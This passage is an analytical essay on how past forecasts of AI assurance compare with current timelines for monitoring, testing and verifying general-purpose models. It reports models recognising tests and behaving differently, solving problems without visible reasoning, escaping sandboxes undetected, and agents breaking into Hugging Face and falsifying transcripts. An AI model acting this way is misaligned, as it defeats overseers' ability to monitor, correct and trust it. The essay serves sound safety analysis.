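Most of the surviving forecasts come from American government bodies or from researchers they paid, which partly reflects the history of the subject. According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), technology forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to identify militarily important technologies. The participants at Asilomar were also mostly American, and the slides by Pecheur and colleagues list only three from European universities.

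Companies had reasons to keep their forecasts private, and military forecasts may still be secret. European railway engineers or Japanese robot makers may have had quite different expectations, but the record is too sparse to tell. It is also unclear which way these gaps distort the result. Agencies that want money for vehicles have a reason to promise them soon, while researchers who want money for a hard problem have a reason to say it will take a long time. The record contains both kinds of forecast, and they erred or succeeded in the directions those incentives would suggest.

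The 20-year estimate survives because the organisers of one workshop repeated what they had heard from another. If a different working group had said "ten years", its forecast might have been forgotten when it failed, or might never have been published. One correct estimate from an unknown number of attempts is weak evidence that the forecasters had any special skill.

None of the 17 forecasts covers adversarial examples, which motivated much of the work on verifying neural networks after 2013, or advance approval of changes to a learned medical device. Nor do any cover the use of AI systems to write the proofs, which brought one of Hoare's missed goals within reach a few years late.

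## Present timelines for assuring AI, judged by that record

Most current forecasts about assuring AI concern general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which nobody was discussing around 2000. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and search for security flaws. These models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. Developers cannot yet guarantee that these agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

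### How developers assure a general-purpose model

Developers combine several kinds of partial evidence. Capability tests measure what a model is able to do, such as break into a company's network. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do, for example when cheating would be the easiest way to finish a task. After release, developers monitor the model in use, often with a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. Rushby wanted a simple, trusted component for this job, but these AI monitors are neural networks that nobody has verified.

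A safety case connects the evidence to a claim. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or other AI systems shown to be trustworthy judge it safe. Capability tests support the first argument, but it fails as models become more capable. The developer then has to rely on monitors and behaviour tests, which are harder to evaluate.

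Outside assessors have also begun to work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This gives the public better information, but publishing a critical report is different from refusing a certificate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would go further. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license. He also wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

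### Old problems in new models

Developers of general-purpose models publish specifications of a sort, long documents about how their models should behave, but these use ordinary words such as "honest". If a model gives a tactful answer that leaves out an unwelcome fact, one tester may mark it honest and another misleading, so the score partly measures how the testers understand the word.

Testing is also less representative than it was for flight controllers, because users can type anything and some look for failures. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei notes that developers can discover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only by trying things. If one prompt in a million works, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, but once an attacker posts one online, thousands of people can use it in a day. The failure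 rate therefore depends on the users as well as the model.

It is also hard to keep a general-purpose model within its range of expertise. The wrappers that participants at Asilomar suggested would reject unfamiliar inputs, but almost every long prompt is new, so a wrapper that blocked all of them would make the model practically useless.

NASA still has the problem in its own field. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster from the Goddard Space Flight Center, Lin and Logsdon (2026) call complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical for learned autonomy. They add that evidence about a model does not automatically apply to the system that contains it. Hinchey and colleagues made a similar complaint about autonomous systems at a Goddard workshop 25 years earlier.

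### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose model can detect that a scenario looks artificial and behave differently because of it, a problem specialists around 2000 did not have to deal with. The network on NASA's F-15, for example, responded to its inputs the same way whether they came from a simulator or a real flight.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry 2026), a personal blog, describes a test from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers put the model through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. It took no harmful action, but in more than 80 scenarios it said it suspected a test. By the arithmetic used earlier for cars, 100 clean results would give 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful action is below 3%. Researchers then altered the model's internal activity so that it mentioned tests less often. With some of these alterations, it took the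 harmful action in as many as 8% or 9% of scenarios, while random alterations had no such effect.

The experiment shows that the original 3% limit applied only when the model suspected it was being tested, which it may not usually do at work. It does not prove that the model was hiding bad intentions. The alterations may have had other effects, and Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst altered version did no worse than the model's predecessor, at about 11%.

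By late 2026, AISI had found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of one set of tests. Suppose a model with that rate of suspicion behaves well in 1,000 tests. If the 960 tests in which it was suspicious are no evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, only 40 useful tests remain, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.5%. Excluding all 960 is probably too strict, but nobody knows how much weight to give them.

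Realistic tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work that autumn. Such restrictions make tests safer, but may also make them less like real use and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

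### Monitors that miss more

If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, its developer can still try to catch bad behaviour as it happens. AISI defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch what the model doesn't write down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could do this only with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning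 when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

Another AISI test examined whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure matters more for a safety case based on outside controls, because such a case has to hold even if the model tries to escape. The same monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

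In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The warning can't be scored because it had no date or threshold, and the institute was checking its own prediction. But the warning was right about the direction, as were most of the judgements of difficulty from around 2000.

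Monitors also help only if they are running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that monitor was not running at the time. Investigators later relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts assessed.

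### Goals set by AI companies

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people, and alignment means making it follow human intentions. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast scale. To check that researcher, the team would use AI to help evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

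OpenAI's goal is easier to score than most because the company said that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community. It did not say how much of that community would have to agree, but in December 2026 the community was clearly not convinced. AISI's researchers wrote that alignment was not solved, and the companies themselves were asking for more time. OpenAI had disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed the goal, but it is very unlikely to meet it.

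Amodei's essay of April 2025 set a goal for interpretability. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers use a method called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons, known as features, that each correspond to one concept. They can strengthen or weaken a feature to check that it affects the model's behaviour, and they can trace how one feature activates another. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce "Austin".

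Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of them. It aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei separately said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the diagnostic tool would arrive three to nine years after the systems it was meant to examine.

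"By 2027" might mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Most model problems" is harder to interpret, because nobody has a list of all the problems in a model. Anthropic had tried to address this by having a team secretly train a fault into a model and asking other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. Counting planted faults would let researchers calculate the share found, although artificial faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

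Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Smith announced the change for DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was now concentrating on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down and partly because the need to investigate real incidents was growing. Some of the team's tools are already part of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

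That falls short of reliable detection, so Anthropic had not reached its goal by early December 2026. The change of priorities could still help, because detecting that a model is planning to deceive someone requires much less than a full account of its workings, and narrower claims have usually become practical first. But the change also makes Amodei's longer-term bet look less secure, since fewer people are now working directly towards a complete scan.

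### Vision 2045

Aviation researchers have chosen a later date. In 2022 Boeing and NASA led a project to work out which verification and validation technologies autonomous aircraft will need. Engineers from Collins Aerospace and GE took part, along with three universities and advisers from the FAA. They expected people to move gradually from controlling the aircraft to supervising them, and run-time monitoring to become more important. They also asked where standards such as DO-178C fall short and how to account for the undocumented ways human pilots keep flights safe.

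*Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, from the Center for Autonomy at the University of Texas, reports that the work led to a NASA report proposing a future course for the research. The project's stated aims contain no intermediate dates or pass marks, so no one will be able to judge whether the vision was achieved on time. The year 2045 is a planning horizon, much like the research agenda that US agencies wrote in 2001.

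### Proposals for provable safety

Some researchers want assurance that doesn't rely on tests that models recognise or monitors that models evade. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable human-level AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general design in 2024, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to developing it through its Safeguarded AI programme.

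The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification. Suppose an AI system proposes tomorrow's schedule for a power grid. The world model describes the lines, power stations and likely demand, and the specification might require the supply to continue if any one line fails. The AI system has to provide a proof with its schedule, and a small program called a gatekeeper rejects the schedule if the proof is invalid, so nobody needs to trust the system that wrote it.

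Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that descriptions of the physical world are too incomplete to support strong guarantees about it. In the grid example, a heatwave might make two lines fail together even though the model treats failures as independent. The proof might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million if the model is right. But if engineers are only 99% sure that it is, they cannot rule out an overall chance of about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proved figure.

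Supporters reply that engineers already accept imperfect models when they approve bridges, and that a model people can inspect is better than a neural network they can't. Engineers can also make the model cautious, for instance by having it allow for any two power lines failing at once. This is a good answer for power grids and other systems that engineers understand well, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. To prove that an answer about biology will never help anyone make a weapon, researchers would need a model of what each reader already knows and might do next.

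Events since 2024 have shown that sceptics were wrong to think proofs would take too much labour, since AI now writes them in enormous quantities. Specifications and world models are still scarce, and no gatekeeper of this kind is publicly known to be running a power grid. Safeguarded AI's aims are research goals, so they should not be graded as predictions. The approach seems most likely to succeed first in narrow engineering uses, where it would work much like a run-time monitor with a stronger guarantee.

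### How soon the systems may arrive

Forecast timelines for AI capability are now far shorter than the timelines of any of these assurance plans. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

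Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7. Their different extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

These dates have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight change. Even the group's most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The method missed badly within three months, and it could be wrong again, in either direction. But the group states its definitions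 and probabilities, so its forecasts can be checked in a way that "at least 20 years" could not.

Others give similar timelines. Henry reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in November that there was a real risk of broadly superhuman AI in "half a year to two years".

| Forecast or goal | Made in | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core challenges of aligning superintelligence (goal) | 2023 | July 2027 | Unsolved; OpenAI disbanded the original team |
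| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems (goal) | 2025 | 2027 | Tools in use, but not as a primary defence |
| A reliable "MRI for AI" (forecast) | 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Two leading teams no longer focus on complete explanations |
| Verification and validation for autonomous aircraft (planning horizon) | 2022 | 2045 | Roadmap written |
| Superhuman AI researcher (forecast) | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet due |
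| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (forecast, 35% to 65%) | 2026 | Before 2028 | Not yet due |

Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align such a researcher. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argues for slowing capability down so that risk prevention has time to catch up. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Anthropic postponed the model's main training from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. These delays are very short compared with the years that earlier assurance methods needed. They may also make the AI Futures forecasts harder to score, since people could disagree about whether a series of such pauses is a "substantial" slowdown.

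### Do past delays imply decades?

On a pessimistic reading of this record, methods that researchers are only now inventing for general-purpose models might not be accepted until the 2040s. Run-time monitors took about 15 years from proposal to acceptance, and formal verification of neural networks has gone more than 25 years without any known acceptance. The old obstacles have also returned. The F-16's monitor could rely on measured height, but no comparable instrument detects bad advice from a general-purpose model.

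But three methods are a very small sample, and some of the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the problem. Few people wanted proofs about neural networks while regulators accepted other evidence. When the Air Force made ground-collision avoidance a priority, the F-35 received it about seven years ahead of schedule. AI companies have much more money and a more urgent need than the researchers who met at Asilomar, so similar problems may now take less time.

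Delays in assurance normally keep an airliner on the ground, because an authority must accept the evidence for it before it flies. Companies have released general-purpose models without comparable acceptance. If assurance for these models takes another 15 years, people will likely use them with weak assurance in the meantime, unless governments adopt rules like those Amodei proposes.

### How far AI could shorten the wait

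Past delays could still apply even if AI does the research, because faster research doesn't by itself shorten the time needed to gather evidence and win acceptance. Suppose a method would once have taken 17 years, with 10 for research and then 7 for evidence and acceptance. If AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls to 8 years, and even instant research would only reduce it to 7.

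In general, the wait is R/a + E/b, where R is the number of years research originally took, E is the number of years evidence and acceptance originally took, and a and b are how many times faster each becomes. The table varies both the speeds and how the original 17 years are split between R and E. Its first column of results uses a speedup of 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues estimate for current AI progress, though assurance research may be speeding up by more or less than that.

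| Original years of research and evidence | Research 1.7 times faster | Research 10 times faster | Research 10 times and evidence 2 times faster | Both 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 12 | 14.9 years | 12.5 years | 6.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 and 7 | 12.9 years | 8.0 years | 4.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 14 and 3 | 11.2 years | 4.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

If research were ten times faster, the wait would range from about 4 to more than 12 years, depending on how much of the original delay was research. For run-time monitors, 8 of the 15 years came after the first demonstration, so faster research alone would have shortened the wait by less than half.

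The speed-up may also come late. If research continues at its old pace for one year before becoming ten times faster, the middle row's 8 years becomes 8.9. But researchers have already been working on general-purpose models for several years, so less than the full 10 years of research may remain. For a method starting from nothing in December 2026, even the table's shortest wait would last until about August 2028, which is after the date Lifland and colleagues give for a superhuman AI researcher.

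### Can AI speed up the evidence?

How long it takes to assure an AI system depends on the kind of evidence needed. AI can write tests, run them in parallel and look for unusual failures around the clock. General-purpose models can also accumulate operating experience much faster than cars. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and its developer wants 95% confidence that it causes a certain harm in fewer than one conversation in a billion. The developer would need 3 billion conversations without that harm, which would take 30 days.

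The calculation assumes that somebody would notice every case. If a monitor catches only half of them, the developer needs 60 days. If nobody knows what share the monitor catches, days without a detected case prove very little, so falling monitorability could lengthen the evidence stage even as testing gets faster. Some harms also take time to appear. Criminals might exploit a flaw in an agent's code a year after the agent wrote it, so a month without complaints would not show that the code was safe.

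AI-generated evidence can also be hard to trust, because a model that designs tests for its successor may share the successor's weaknesses. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults together miss about 1%, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%. Proof assistants avoid this problem by checking proofs with a trusted kernel, but no such kernel can check whether an experiment was well designed. OpenAI's 2023 plan had the same problem, since the team would have had to validate its automated researcher before trusting its findings.

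Acceptance is even harder to speed up. AI could draft answers to the 1,800 comments on aviation's proposed machine-learning standard in an afternoon, but manufacturers and authorities would still have to agree with the answers. An authority can also accept a system sooner by allowing weaker evidence or more risk, but that wouldn't improve anyone's understanding of the system.

AI systems also keep changing while they are being assessed. If gathering evidence about a model takes six months and the developer releases a new one every three, the evidence will be two versions out of date when it is ready. The FDA's approach of approving a procedure for changes in advance might help, but it works best when the changes are small and a fixed test can detect failure, and a new model with unexpected abilities meets neither condition.

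It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to greatly shorten the delays for narrow claims that a computer can check. But for claims about how a general-purpose model will behave in untested situations, there is no good reason yet to expect the evidence stage to shrink as fast as the research.

### What a good forecast would specify

A useful forecast of AI assurance would specify whether it covers today's models or the most capable models at the date it predicts for. Someone might reasonably expect researchers to assure a model like GPT-6 Astra by 2032, but not the best model of 2032. The forecast "AI will be safe by 2032" doesn't distinguish between these, so it could prove right for one and wrong for the other.

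A forecast also needs to name the claim, the uses it covers, the stage of adoption and the body that will judge the result. For example, a forecaster might write, "By 31 December 2030, a regulator with the power to block release will have accepted a safety case for a general-purpose model that can do most professional office work, and that case will not depend on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe." Without the last clause, a developer could meet the forecast by submitting an old, weak model.

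Probabilities for several dates are better than a single year. A forecast of "10% by 2028, 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2035" can be marked down for being too slow or too fast, while a lower bound can be wrong in only one direction. Forecasters should also say how their probabilities would change if companies slow down or a new law requires outside approval. Otherwise, the forecast may become impossible to score, as Lowry's did when methods improved.

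Anthropic's interpretability goal could be rewritten in this form. An outside team might hide 100 different faults in a range of models and require the tools to find at least 80 of them, with no more than five false alarms, by the end of 2027. If the tools found exactly 80, the true detection rate could still be between about 71% and 87%. That range would apply only to faults similar to those the team had chosen.

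Finally, someone outside the company needs to be able to check the answer. Henry quotes Christiano as saying that the evidence needed to forecast even the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside AI developers. Embedded assessors could help by publishing the same measurements for each new model, including how often it recognises that it is being tested and how many planted faults its monitors catch. After a few years, forecasters would have a trend in assurance to extrapolate, which the Pentagon's planners lacked in 2001.
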